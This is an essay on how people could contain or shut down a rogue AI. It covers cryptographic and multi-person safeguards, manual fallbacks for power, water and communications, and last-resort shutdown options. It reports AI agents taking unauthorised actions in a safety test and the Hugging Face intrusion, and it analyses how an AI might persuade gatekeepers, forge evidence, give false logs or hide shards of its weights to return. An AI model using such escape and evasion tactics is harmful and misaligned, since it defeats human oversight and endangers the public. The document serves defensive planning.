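Spreading command widely would achieve little if an AI far more intelligent than any human could hack or talk its way into every centre. RAND researchers Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* that it might not be able to. They summarise a 2025 report's hypothesis that people can build reliable safeguards against such an AI, but they don't claim to have proved it and don't expect perfect containment.

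The argument starts from limits that apply to any intelligence. Some calculations take more steps than any computer could perform. No one can extract information from a message that does not contain it. Moving matter takes time and energy. Security engineers can turn these limits into building blocks called primitives and combine those into protocols. They can then add working practices that keep the protocols usable, and test the result against an explicit description of what the attacker can do.

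The report illustrates the method with two people, Alice and Bob, who exchange a message that an AI called AIvan tries to read. As AIvan's assumed abilities grow, from finding stored keys to inventing new physics, Alice and Bob add layers of protection. They take their keys offline, then put their equipment inside metal enclosures that block radio signals, then adopt encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Finally they use a one-time pad, which combines the message with a string of random characters that is at least as long as the message and used only once.

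No amount of intelligence can work out a message encrypted with a one-time pad from the scrambled text alone. If AIvan intercepts 14 scrambled characters, one possible key turns them into ATTACK AT DAWN and another, equally likely, turns them into RETREAT AT SIX. The scrambled text contains no information about which is right. Ordinary encryption depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, but nobody has proved that a fast method doesn't exist, and a superintelligence might find one.

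Governments could use one-time pads to warn each other during a takeover. A one-terabyte drive full of random characters could protect 500 million messages of 2,000 characters each. Somebody has to deliver the drive by hand beforehand. Each message also needs a secret authentication code, because a pad alone hides the message's contents but doesn't prove who sent it.

The report also recommends air gaps and limits on how much data can leave a system. Vermeer and Heitzenrater treat people as a "side channel", a way around the protocol. They argue that persuasion is an uncertain method of attack that may expose the attacker. Persuasion is even less certain to work when several people must approve an action, or when a secret is split among them so that no one person can reveal it. In their view safeguards don't need to be unbreakable, because each layer uses up the AI's time, computing power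 or energy and gives people another chance to notice the attack.

### The Existential Risk Observatory's reply

The Existential Risk Observatory welcomed the attempt but thought the recommended safeguards too weak. Human attackers have already beaten several of them. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, reached the control systems of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz although they had no internet connection. It probably arrived on a USB drive, and it wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges. An attacker can defeat a metal enclosure by persuading someone to open it, and encryption by persuading someone to give up the key. A limit on data may not stop a short harmful message.

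The Observatory also describes Yudkowsky's experiment from more than a decade ago, in which he played an AI locked in a box and tried to talk a human gatekeeper into letting him out. He often succeeded, but not always. The Observatory concludes that a lone gatekeeper is unreliable but not useless, and it considers putting several people in series the strongest part of the RAND report.

Stuxnet supports both sides to some extent. It shows that an air gap doesn't keep a determined attacker out, and the Iranians discovered the cause only after the damage. But the attackers needed extensive preparation, people or devices to carry the worm inside, and detailed knowledge of the plant, and Natanz went on enriching uranium. Vermeer and Heitzenrater hope for roughly this kind of delay and exposure. A few months' delay would be much less useful if AI abilities were growing too fast for people to respond.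 The RAND report also calls for security teams to keep re-evaluating their defences, which could take years.

The Observatory's other main objection is the scale of the task. An AI might kill 1 percent of humanity, about 82 million people, to frighten the rest into submission. To prevent that, people would have to protect nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, water and food supplies, power plants and millions of self-driving cars, in every country. Adding layers of trustworthy people around all of these would be enormously expensive, and an AI that invented a new weapon would not need any of them. The Observatory still sees a great advantage over safeguards inside the laboratory, because protecting the targets would work against any AI, including one that a careless company or a criminal had released. It would like governments to give fewer people access to the most dangerous weapons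 and controls, and to make an attacker persuade a longer chain of people.

### How much ten gatekeepers add

Suppose ten people must all agree before anyone can use a weapon, and an AI has a 50% chance of persuading each of them. If their decisions are independent, the AI has about a 1 in 1,000 chance (0.5^10) of persuading all ten.

The answer changes if some arguments work on everybody. Suppose one attempt in twenty uses an argument that nobody can resist, perhaps a perfectly forged order or a fake emergency. If each person's overall chance of giving in is still 50 percent, the other nineteen attempts must work on each person 47.4 percent of the time. The chance of persuading all n people is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.474ⁿ.

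| Gatekeepers who must all agree | All decide independently | One argument in twenty works on everybody |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 26% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 5.0% |

After the first five, extra gatekeepers add hardly any protection unless they also make it less likely that one argument could persuade them all. It would help more to choose people who differ from one another, work in different places and have separate sources of information, so that a single forgery can't fool everyone.

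An AI could also try repeatedly. If each attempt had a one in 1,024 chance of success, an AI that could try 710 times would succeed at least once about half the time. But if half of the people who refuse also raise an alarm that ends the attempts, the AI's chance of succeeding before it is exposed falls to about one in 500, however many times it is willing to try. Gatekeepers therefore need an easy way to report an approach, and no reason to fear looking foolish if they do. Universal arguments would weaken this protection too, since nobody who heard one would refuse and raise an alarm.

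### The costs of more hands

If several centres can each use a weapon alone, every new centre adds a chance of unauthorised use. Suppose the chance is one in 1,000 a year for each centre. Over fifty years, the chance of at least one unauthorised use would be about 5 percent with one centre and 39 percent with ten. Spreading nuclear weapons to more commanders, or to more countries, would therefore be a dangerous way to resist an AI.

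Requiring everyone's consent has the opposite problem, because an AI that wanted to stop a country from defending itself would have to persuade only one person to refuse. A voting rule between the two extremes can guard against both failures. The table assumes that ten people decide independently and that an AI has a 10 percent chance of persuading each of them, either to approve an attack they would otherwise reject or to block a defence they would otherwise support.

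| Approvals needed | Chance that the AI gets a use it wants | Chance that the AI blocks a use it fears |
|---|---|---|
| Any 1 of 10 | 65% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Any 6 of 10 | 0.015% | 0.16% |
| All 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 65% |

Cryptographers can enforce a six-of-ten rule by splitting a key into ten shares so that any six reconstruct it and five reveal nothing. The rule works only while each person is hard to persuade. If the AI had a 50 percent chance of persuading each person, it would get its way 38 percent of the time in the second column and 62 percent in the third.

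More people also take longer to decide. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to travel between Russia and the United States, and ten officials speaking for three minutes each in turn would use all of it. Extra signatures do the least harm when a country has submarines that can survive a first strike, because it can wait before retaliating, or when it is considering first use, because it has less reason to hurry. Slowness can also help prevent escalation. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, warns that without human supervision, attacking and defending AI agents could drive each other into escalating cyberattacks.

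Shared software can undo much of the benefit of having many centres. In July 2024 one faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, stopping work at otherwise unconnected airlines, hospitals and banks. Suppose ten armed forces buy their command software from three suppliers, and an AI has a 30 percent chance of compromising each supplier, independently of the others. It would have a 2.7 percent chance of reaching all ten forces, compared with about six in a million if each force had its own supplier.

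Centres that use separate software could still take advice from the same AI model. If every ministry and general staff asks it what to do, they may reach the same decision even if no attacker has captured them, and a commander who ignores the advice may look reckless. The gradual loss of control that Sienicki and Sienicki describe could then happen in all the centres at once. To avoid this, some staff in each centre would have to practise making decisions without the model, and leaders would have to accept that these decisions will sometimes be slower or worse.

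## Running power, water and communications without networked computers

Staff who can make decisions without an AI's advice still need electricity, water and a way to send orders. An AI that controlled the computers running these services could punish a country for disobeying without using armed robots.

Human occupiers have done something similar. In September 1944 Dutch railway workers went on strike at the request of their government in exile. The Germans brought in their own railway staff and blocked food shipments to the western Netherlands for several weeks. About 20,000 people died in the famine that winter. An AI could be more selective, blacking out one rebellious city and leaving its neighbours connected until the city's residents turned on their own leaders.

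Jackson's RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) mentions AI systems that disrupt infrastructure to secure more power for themselves. It draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that when the parts of a system depend closely on each other and have little spare time or capacity, a failure may spread before people understand it. The same lack of slack makes threats more effective. An AI's leverage depends on how long people can go without a service and how long they would need to restore it themselves. If a city's water tanks hold a day's supply and engineers can reconnect the pumps in six hours, an AI gains little by cutting the power, but if reconnecting them takes three weeks, the city has to give in or evacuate.

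Stored water, food and fuel let people last longer when power, water or communications fail. Operators can restore service sooner if they have a manual or analog fallback, which is a way to run a system by hand or with non-digital equipment.

### The attack on Ukraine's electricity distributors

On 23 December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. The most detailed public account is *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by SANS, a security training institute, and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre. The hackers got in by emailing infected Office documents to staff at three regional distribution companies. They stole passwords and spent more than six months learning how each company ran its network.

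At about 3:35 in the afternoon, the attackers began using the companies' own control software to open circuit breakers, the heavy switches that connect and disconnect substations. *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an account by the American cyber security agency CISA based on interviews with those involved, puts all three attacks within 30 minutes of each other. *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (Sobczak and Behr, 2016) describes workers watching helplessly as the substations went off. SANS and E-ISAC count at least 27 substations and suspect there were more, which seems likely, since one of the three companies alone reported 30.

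The hackers also tried to slow the recovery. They wiped computers, scheduled the backup power in the companies' own buildings to switch off, and flooded a call centre with thousands of calls. They also corrupted the devices that carry commands from the control room to the substations, so replacing the computers would not have been enough to restore remote control.

Staff restored power by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. According to OT Security Notes (2026), a set of teaching notes, the power returned in one to six hours, but the computer systems took months to recover fully. CISA reported that all three companies were still working under constraints after the power returned.

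The speed of such a recovery depends on how many crews know what to do. If each substation takes 45 minutes, including the drive, ten crews can switch on 30 substations in two and a quarter hours, while two crews would need more than eleven hours.

The Ukrainian crews had some advantages that people fighting an AI might lack. SANS and E-ISAC rate the attack as minor on a national scale, because it hit local distribution and left most of the country's grid running. The roads were open, and the hackers had not damaged any large transformers. They had also corrupted devices at the substations, which cut off one of their own routes for opening the breakers again. A more patient attacker would keep that route open and switch the power off again as soon as the crews left. Crews therefore need to disable remote control at each site before they restore power.

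The Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Securing Energy Infrastructure Act* (2019) notes that the attack on Ukraine's grid could have been worse if Ukraine had not relied on manual technology more than most American utilities do. A grid with newer equipment and fewer field staff might have taken longer to recover.

### Slower recoveries at Colonial Pipeline and Norsk Hydro

In May 2021 criminals locked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which runs the largest refined-fuel pipeline in the United States. The company shut down all 8,850 kilometres as a precaution. *CI Fortify* (2025), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate, uses the case to show how a breach of office computers can stop physical operations. Colonial ran one of its lines by hand, but only while nearby stocks lasted. Most of the pipeline stayed shut for five days, and the East Coast had fuel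 shortages for a week.

Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer, kept more of its business going after a similar attack in March 2019. Its smelters ran almost normally with extra manual work. The division that presses aluminium into finished shapes fell to about half its usual output, and one of its units was still almost stopped a week later. The company estimated that the first week cost it 300 million to 350 million kroner (roughly $40 million). Workers found old paper instructions, and some retired employees came back to help. A smelter does much the same thing every day, but press operators need to know which shapes each customer ordered. Although they could run the machines manually, the office systems that tracked orders had no manual mode.

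Small systems can be easier to run by hand. When hackers took over a controller at a pumping station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, in November 2023, staff switched it off and ran the pumps manually, and customers did not lose their water. *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology*, by CISA and its partners, urges every operator to practise manual operation and routinely test standby systems.

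### American research on analog devices

In June 2016, less than six months after the Ukrainian attack, four US senators introduced a bill to test simpler technology on the country's grid. A version became law in December 2019. The Senate committee's report describes a two-year pilot in the national laboratories, with $10 million for the research and $1.5 million for a working group and reports to Congress. Companies would take part voluntarily. The enacted text, which CustomsMobile reprints, lists analog systems first among the technologies to evaluate.

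The programme has mostly produced documents. The Department of Energy's *Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force* lists a national engineering strategy, a searchable collection of more than 75 security standards, model designs for substations and control centres, and 20 newly described types of weakness. It lists no tests of analog devices and says the final report is "coming soon", so the public still can't tell from this programme how well such devices work or what they would cost. The $11.5 million comes to about $210 for each of the country's roughly 55,000 transmission substations, which is enough to study them but not refit them.

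Idaho National Laboratory, a government laboratory that specialises in nuclear energy and control systems, has a more developed method called consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering (CCE). It assumes that a skilled and determined attacker will get into the network. The laboratory's *CCE Phase 1-4 Reference Document* (2023) describes four phases, in which a team picks the few outcomes that the organisation could not tolerate, maps the systems involved, works out how an attacker would cause each outcome, and changes the design to prevent it. The aim, according to the laboratory's *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering* (2021), is to find engineering solutions and not only better computer security.

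In 2007, the laboratory's researchers destroyed a 2.25-megawatt diesel generator by sending commands that opened and closed its breakers out of step with the grid. Better passwords might have kept an attacker out, but a separate device that physically prevents an out-of-step generator from reconnecting would protect it even if the attacker got in. A valve too narrow to release a dangerous dose of chlorine gives the same kind of protection, and an attacker couldn't override either one with commands, however intelligent it was.

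The method is weakest in its first phase, because engineers can only prevent outcomes they have thought of. The public evidence that it works is also thin. R&D World's *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering*, a promotional entry, describes pilots with a large electric utility and a national security platform as transformationally effective but gives no figures.

### Official guidance on operating in isolation

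Governments have recently asked operators to plan for disconnections much longer than the Ukrainian outage. Under Australian guidance from October 2025, operators should be able to cut vital control systems off from all other networks for three months while still delivering critical services, and to rebuild those systems completely from tested offline backups. CISA started a similar programme in May 2026, which calls for safe operation in isolation for weeks or months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*. Matthew Rogers, who leads CISA's work on industrial control systems, says in DataBreachToday's *CISA Urges OT Operators to Plan for Worst Case Scenarios* (2026) that the programme is about what to do when cyber security fails.

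On 28 July 2026 the two agencies, the FBI and international partners published detailed advice, the Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026). Its example is a fictional electricity transmission company that isolates itself in five steps:

1. Stop remote workers from reaching the control network.
2. Stop staff on the premises from reaching it remotely too.
3. Cut its links to office computers.
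4. Cut the less important links to other utilities.
5. Isolate it completely.

A control network may unexpectedly stop working when disconnected because it depends on an office server to check passwords or on the internet to set its clocks. The agencies therefore advise operators to test isolating all their vital systems together, since testing one at a time may miss some dependencies. They also advise keeping a paper copy of the plan. Contract terms and licences can also block isolation or recovery, and CISA has asked equipment suppliers to identify any that would, according to TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation*.

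The agencies accept that complete isolation may be impossible for a company with widely spread sites. They recommend that such a company encrypt its links and treat the telephone network as potentially hostile.

All of this guidance assumes human attackers and trustworthy machines inside the boundary. If a utility lets an AI system run its control room, isolating the control room leaves the AI connected to the equipment. CISA's advice after the Ukrainian attack fits this case better, because it was to plan on the assumption that the control system is "actively working counter to the safe operation of the process". Under that assumption, staff would have to switch the system off and run the plant without it.

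### Restarting a dead grid

The Ukrainian crews could restore power by closing breakers because the grid behind them was still live. After a total blackout there would be no live grid to reconnect to, and most power stations cannot start by themselves because their pumps, fans and controls need electricity.

Operators have to restart a grid from a station that can start on its own batteries or diesel engine, often a hydroelectric dam. That station sends power down a line to a larger one, which can then start too. Operators reconnect customers in small blocks because supply has to match demand from second to second, and connecting too many at once can lower the current's frequency and shut the stations off again. Matching supply to demand is harder after an outage because refrigerators and heaters that have been off for hours all start at the same time. Engineers usually build several separate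 live sections of the grid and join them once their frequencies match.

Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025. Portugal's transmission grid was running again about 12 hours later, and Spain's after about 16. Both countries had working control computers, and France and Morocco supplied electricity to help Spain restart. A country recovering from a worldwide attack might have to restart its grid without working control computers or electricity from its neighbours.

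DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, aimed to develop tools that would let engineers restart a grid within seven days of a cyberattack. It tested them on Plum Island, off Long Island, where engineers tried to restart a small isolated network while a team of hackers attacked it. The equipment was real, but a national grid is thousands of times larger than that network.

People cannot operate broken equipment by hand. The United States lacks the factories to make its own extra-high-voltage transformers, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Securing the Modern Grid* (2026), and replacements can take more than a year to arrive. An AI that wrecked transformers would do lasting harm, but it would also be less able to coerce people, because it could no longer offer to restore power.

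### Radio, paper and couriers

Engineers restarting a grid must talk to each other across long distances, but the batteries on mobile phone masts usually last only a few hours. SANS and E-ISAC advise utilities to set up a separate means of communication, because future attackers might go beyond jamming a call centre and cut the lines.

Shortwave radio can reach across a continent without relay stations, because the signal bounces off the upper atmosphere. After Hurricane Maria knocked out about 95 percent of Puerto Rico's mobile masts in 2017, the American Red Cross brought in 22 amateur radio operators to pass on messages. If one person dictates at 20 words a minute and another writes it down, one channel can carry 576 messages of 50 words a day. This would be plenty for instructions to power stations, but not for running a bank or a tax office. Radio would also be useful if governments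 shut down the internet to contain an AI.

An AI could imitate a dispatcher's voice on the radio, so operators would need authentication codes on paper, handed out in advance like the one-time pads that Vermeer and Heitzenrater recommend. It could also jam the frequencies if it controlled nearby transmitters. Jamming would not stop couriers carrying paper messages, though they would be slower than radio.

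Organisations may have to work on paper for months. Ireland's health service shut down its computers after a ransomware attack in May 2021, and hospitals went back to handwritten notes and hand-carried test results. The service cancelled many appointments, and restoring the systems took until September.

### Growing food without electricity or industry

Modern farms depend on fertiliser, pesticides, diesel and spare parts, and the factories that make them need electricity. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a non-profit, studies how to feed people if these supplies stop. David Denkenberger, Baum's co-author on the study of isolated refuges, helped found it.

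Jessica Moersdorf and colleagues, including ALLFED researchers, modelled what a worldwide loss of electrical infrastructure would do to maize, rice, soybeans and wheat. They estimated that yields would fall by 15 to 37 percent in the first year, depending on the crop, while farmers rationed the remaining fuel and fertiliser. Once these ran out, yields would be 35 to 48 percent below normal. Parts of Europe and the Americas could lose up to 75 percent. Most African countries would lose much less, because their farmers already use fewer industrial inputs.

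The world could in principle survive losses on this scale. Farmers harvest nearly 6,000 kilocalories of edible crops per person per day. A 48 percent loss would leave about 3,100, and an average person needs roughly 2,300. But people would have to eat much of the grain that now goes to livestock and biofuel, and move it from places with a surplus to places without one. ALLFED's suggestions include draught animals, sailing ships and vehicles that run on gas from heated wood, which many Europeans drove during the Second World War. Most of this work is modelling, and nobody has tried these measures across a whole modern country.

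In 2021 Denkenberger and three co-authors asked whether the last dollar of a programme of about $30 million to prepare for a loss of industry would do more for the long-term future than a dollar spent on research into the safety of advanced AI. One version of their model, based partly on a poll of people at effective altruism conferences, gave an 88 percent chance that it would. Another, based partly on one author's own estimates, gave about 50 percent. They warned that these confidence levels were probably too high. Their result is a reason to fund the first few million dollars of planning, but weak evidence for spending more.

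### How long a fallback can last

A fallback system lasts only until one of the supplies it needs runs out. The figures below are rough and vary widely between places.

| Reserve | How long it lasts without resupply |
|---|---|
| Batteries on a mobile phone mast | 4–8 hours |
| Water in a town's tanks | about 1 day |
| Food in a supermarket | about 3 days |
| Generator fuel in an American hospital | about 4 days, if it stocks the full 96 hours that hospitals plan for |
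| World grain stocks | 3–4 months of normal use, about half of it in China |

A water company could, on paper, meet the Australian target of three months' isolation and still run out of chlorine in the second week. The agencies warn that in a crisis operators would compete for fuel, chemicals, repair staff and suppliers. Just-in-time delivery makes this worse, because companies that used to keep a month of stock now rely on deliveries that computers order as needed.

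Staffing is another limit. Keeping one post filled around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40 hours a week. Keeping two people at every American transmission substation would take about 460,000 people, nearly four times the number of power-line workers in the country. Most substations don't need constant attention once someone has closed the breakers, so utilities could concentrate on the important ones. Keeping two people at each of 3,000 sites would take about 25,000 workers, which is feasible if they have trained for it.

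Skills fade when nobody uses them, and institutions can restore them more easily while some people still remember them. In 2006 the US Naval Academy stopped requiring students to learn navigation by the stars. It resumed the lessons in 2015, partly because of concern about cyberattacks on satellite navigation, and could do so easily because some officers still knew how. A utility that waits until its last experienced switch operators have retired will have to relearn the job from manuals.

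Some equipment has no manual mode. A solar farm feeds the grid through inverters, electronic converters that cannot work without software. In many new substations, fibre-optic cables and software have replaced the copper wires that once ran from each switch to the control panel. Adding a hand-operated switch is cheap while a plant is being designed and much more expensive afterwards. Utilities automated to save on wages, so few will pay to keep manual controls as well unless a regulator requires it.

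### What fallbacks change in a struggle with an AI

Fallbacks mainly hinder disempowerment, because they let people disobey with less harm to themselves. An AI needs lasting compliance to rule, and a government that can keep the water running by hand for three months can refuse its demands for about that long. The government would have to use that time to regain control of its systems or shut the AI down, since the AI might be able to wait longer. A blackout could also hurt the AI if its data centres draw on the same grid, and crews who can operate breakers by hand can disconnect a data centre from the grid.

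Fallbacks would save lives whenever an attack or a general collapse interrupted essential services, even if the AI had not intended the interruption. At least 246 people died in the Texas winter storm of February 2021, most of them from the cold, after the grid failed to supply enough power for several days. Fallbacks wouldn't stop a pathogen or a release of greenhouse gases.

In a severe pandemic, however, manual operation requires more workers to leave home and share rooms and vehicles, while Patel and colleagues want as few people as possible exposed to infection. Automation protects staff from disease but leaves the plant dependent on computers. Utilities could prepare for both dangers by automating ordinary operation, keeping a manual mode that a small crew can run, and storing reusable respirators for that crew on site.

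## Shutting down an AI that has already spread

Crews who can work breakers by hand can cut power to a data centre, provided they know which one the AI is in. Sienicki and Sienicki say that switching off a dangerous AI depends on spotting it in time, finding the machines it runs on, and interrupting them without creating a greater hazard. Britain's AI Security Institute did all of this within an hour on 28 July 2026, during a test of hacking skills. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* reports that AI agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of the test's 122 runs, and that one invented identities to get malicious code into a public software project. The institute detected unusual data transfers, ended the runs and isolated the computers. It didn't have to search for the agents, because it was running them itself.

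An AI that had copied itself to computers in dozens of countries would be much harder to stop. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers three last resorts: nuclear bursts high above the Earth, a worldwide internet shutdown, and specialised AI that attacks the rogue one. Vermeer chose them because they could reach the whole world and the United States might be able to start them alone at short notice. He told Vox that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities". The paper assumes officials have already identified the AI as an imminent and catastrophic threat.

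### Nuclear bursts high above the Earth

When a nuclear weapon explodes high above the ground, its gamma rays knock electrons loose from the air below. The Earth's magnetic field deflects the electrons, which makes them give off a powerful radio pulse. The pulse has a fast part, a part that resembles lightning, and a slow part that drives currents through long power lines. Vermeer concentrates on the fast part because it does the most damage to electronics.

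The fast pulse can reach about 50,000 volts per metre at ground level. Above a certain size, a bigger bomb adds little to this. At that strength, a wire one centimetre long picks up 500 volts, which could destroy the small components connected to it. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the field tenfold, so the same wire indoors would pick up only 50 volts. Concrete and masonry weaken it less, but still significantly. Many modern devices also have some protection against static electricity.

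To produce the peak field, the weapon has to explode less than about 100 kilometres up. The pulse could then affect more than a million square kilometres, but the field would exceed 75 percent of its peak over only about 100,000, an area the size of Iceland. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 bursts. At 100,000 square kilometres per burst, covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 bursts, and covering all of it would take about 1,500.

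The bursts would have to be spaced out, because the air has to recover between them, and nobody knows how long that takes. The damage also depends on whether a device is switched on, so an AI that detected the first burst might save some of its equipment by switching it off before the next one.

Vermeer thinks the option would be viable only if four assumptions held:

1. The pulse would destroy or disrupt enough of the equipment that the AI needs.
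2. The United States would have enough suitable weapons, and missiles to deliver them.
3. The bursts would hurt the AI more than they hurt people's ability to survive and fight back.
4. Other nuclear powers would not respond with their own weapons.

No one can check the first assumption without setting off such a burst, and large data centres probably have better shielding than most buildings. The third assumption is doubtful because the electricity grid's long wires would pick up far more energy than a server indoors. People could lose power and communications while an AI with shielded robots or stored backups recovered.

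The fourth assumption may be the hardest to meet. To Russia or China, the launches would look like the start of a nuclear attack, and Vermeer warns that even partner nations might respond. The United States would have to explain the launches convincingly beforehand, over channels that the AI might be able to block or imitate. Vermeer thinks it extremely unlikely that all four would hold. If officials knew where the AI was running, they could cut the power there instead.

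### Disconnecting the internet

Shutting down the internet is meant to stop an AI from copying itself to new machines and coordinating the copies it already has. In January 2011 the Egyptian government cut off most of the country for five days by ordering a few internet providers to disconnect. It could do this because those companies were under its authority, but no government has authority over the whole internet.

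The internet consists of separately run networks, about 200,000 by Vermeer's count. They use the Border Gateway Protocol to share information about which addresses each can reach. If the largest backbone companies all withdrew their routes at once, almost the whole internet would become unreachable. But most of these companies are probably outside the United States. Monitoring systems would treat the withdrawal as a fault and might reverse it automatically. A capable AI could also set up new routes through smaller networks that it controlled.

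The domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, would be easier to attack. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, which direct computers to the rest of the system. Nine of the organisations are based in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. If they all shut down their servers, most lookups would probably fail after a day, once the copies stored on other servers had expired. But the system exists mainly because people can't remember long strings of numbers, and an AI could store the addresses it needed. This shutdown would therefore hurt people far more than the AI.

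Physical disconnection would be harder to evade. More than 99 percent of intercontinental traffic travels through undersea cables, of which more than 600 are in use or planned. Networks exchange much of their traffic in over 1,000 shared buildings called internet exchange points. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would disrupt a large majority of traffic. But private links, satellites and connections within countries would keep working, and he considers a complete physical shutdown impossible to carry out in time to be useful.

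An incomplete shutdown would still slow an AI's spread. A two-terabyte model takes about four and a half hours to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, and would take 18 days over a surviving link a hundred times slower. But a 2,000-character instruction would cross the slower link in less than two milliseconds, so copies already running could still coordinate.

None of these methods would remove the AI from the machines it already occupied. People would have to do that afterwards, without using the internet to organise the work. Facebook faced a small version of this problem in October 2021, when a faulty command disconnected its network for about six hours. Engineers struggled to get into the buildings where they could fix it, partly because the outage had also disabled the company's internal tools.

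### Sending other AI after it

Vermeer's third option would leave the internet running and use two kinds of AI tools to fight the rogue system on the computers it had entered. "Digital vermin", an idea from his colleague Edward Geist, would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up computing power so that the rogue AI had less. "Hunter/killer AI" would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them.

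The vermin and the hunter would both have to break into computers as skilfully as the rogue AI does. Vermeer thinks people would probably have tools with this skill by the time they needed them, since someone would already have built the rogue AI. He is less sure that the tools would win. The vermin would have to keep changing to survive the rogue AI's countermeasures. The hunter would have to be strong enough to beat an adversary free to do anything, while remaining under human control, and these two requirements may be incompatible. But the hunter would have a large advantage in computing power, because its operators could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to rely on hacked machines.

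Either tool could cause new harm. Vermeer suggests building a kill switch into the vermin so that people could remove them after the crisis, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it first. Without one, the vermin might keep slowing computers in hospitals and power stations indefinitely. A hunter that broke into foreign computers could look like an attack by the country that released it.

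Vermeer considers AI tools highly speculative but more likely to work than the other two options. He imagines using the tools first, then shutting down the internet to limit the rogue AI's movements, with nuclear bursts as a last resort. But the tools also need the network to travel, so once the shutdown began they could no longer reach many of the remaining copies.

### Keeping it from coming back

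Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates containing an AI from neutralising it. Officials contain it by cutting off the computers, networks, electricity, factories and robots it depends on. They neutralise it by making sure it can't return when they restore these things. If they skip the second step, they will face the AI again, and it may have learned from its failed attempt.

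He gives the example of an AI that hides pieces of its weights on many people's phones and home computers. A small program monitors the news and reassembles the model once people start to relax their controls. The model might run very slowly, but it would again be running outside human control.

People would have to clean a very large share of the infected devices to stop the AI from rebuilding itself. The mathematics that lets any six of ten officials reconstruct a secret key also works for files. An AI could spread a two-terabyte model over 200,000 devices, with 100 megabytes on each, so that any 20,000 pieces would be enough to rebuild it. People would then have to find and erase more than 90 percent of the pieces. Cleaning infected devices can be slow. Conficker, a computer worm that infected millions of Windows machines from 2008 onwards, was still on about half a million computers a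 decade later, although Microsoft had released a fix before the worm appeared.

According to Gruetzemacher, the surest remedy is to restore electricity but keep the old networks disconnected until new equipment has replaced them. He doubts that governments would accept the losses this would cause unless the damage was already close to threatening humanity's survival. A period with no sign of the AI would also tempt them to reconnect too soon, because they could not tell whether it had been eliminated or was hiding.

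### RAND's robot insurgency exercise

RAND has also tested how officials might respond to a rogue AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise that RAND ran four times, starting in spring 2025. The 50 participants, 17 current or former American officials and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere, played the senior members of the National Security Council and had to advise the president.

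In the first stage of the exercise, a huge cyberattack strikes self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second and final stage, a week later, the participants learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, have spread worldwide and are taking over factories. The agents do not communicate, and their motives are unknown.

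The participants could not settle on a response before they knew the source of the attack, because each suspect required a different one. If China had attacked, they would treat it as an act of war and prepare for China to move against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, the participants would want China in a broad coalition. If it was a rogue AI, they would need China's help immediately to lock down networks.

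Participants in the scenario eventually learned who was responsible, but real officials might never be sure. A rogue AI could leave false evidence pointing to China, and a government could blame a rogue AI for its own attack. If an AI could forge the traces of a Chinese operation perfectly, investigators could not use those traces to tell the two apart. Even without forgery, OpenAI needed a week to trace the Hugging Face intrusion to its own agents.

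Participants therefore looked for "no-regret" measures that would help regardless of who was responsible for the attack. They suggested strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

They also found that the government had no way to shut down only the riskiest machines, no list of which infrastructure to unplug first, and no arrangement with the companies that make these systems, some of them foreign. They wanted a private channel to China set up before any crisis, experts who could quickly analyse an unfamiliar AI, and backup systems for finance, food and health care. One group pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the telephone network they needed to organise a response. In the two groups that discussed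 what to tell the public, some participants wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment the country needed to recover.

All four groups wanted to shut down infected systems and doubted that the government could do it. This is some evidence of a missing capability, but four short games can't show which responses would work, since no one had to carry out the responses and no opponent reacted to them.

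### Agreeing on triggers and authority beforehand

American law may be as large an obstacle as the technology. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut an escaped AI's electricity quickly. If companies refused to act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go to court. Cutting the AI's network connections would require orders to many separate firms, under laws that are untested or poorly suited to the purpose. An AI could lengthen the delay by giving its owner false logs.

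After the Hugging Face attack, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in Congress (DW, *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models*, 2026). Colgan and colleagues argue that current proposals generally focus on who should decide to stop an AI and neglect how to carry out that decision.

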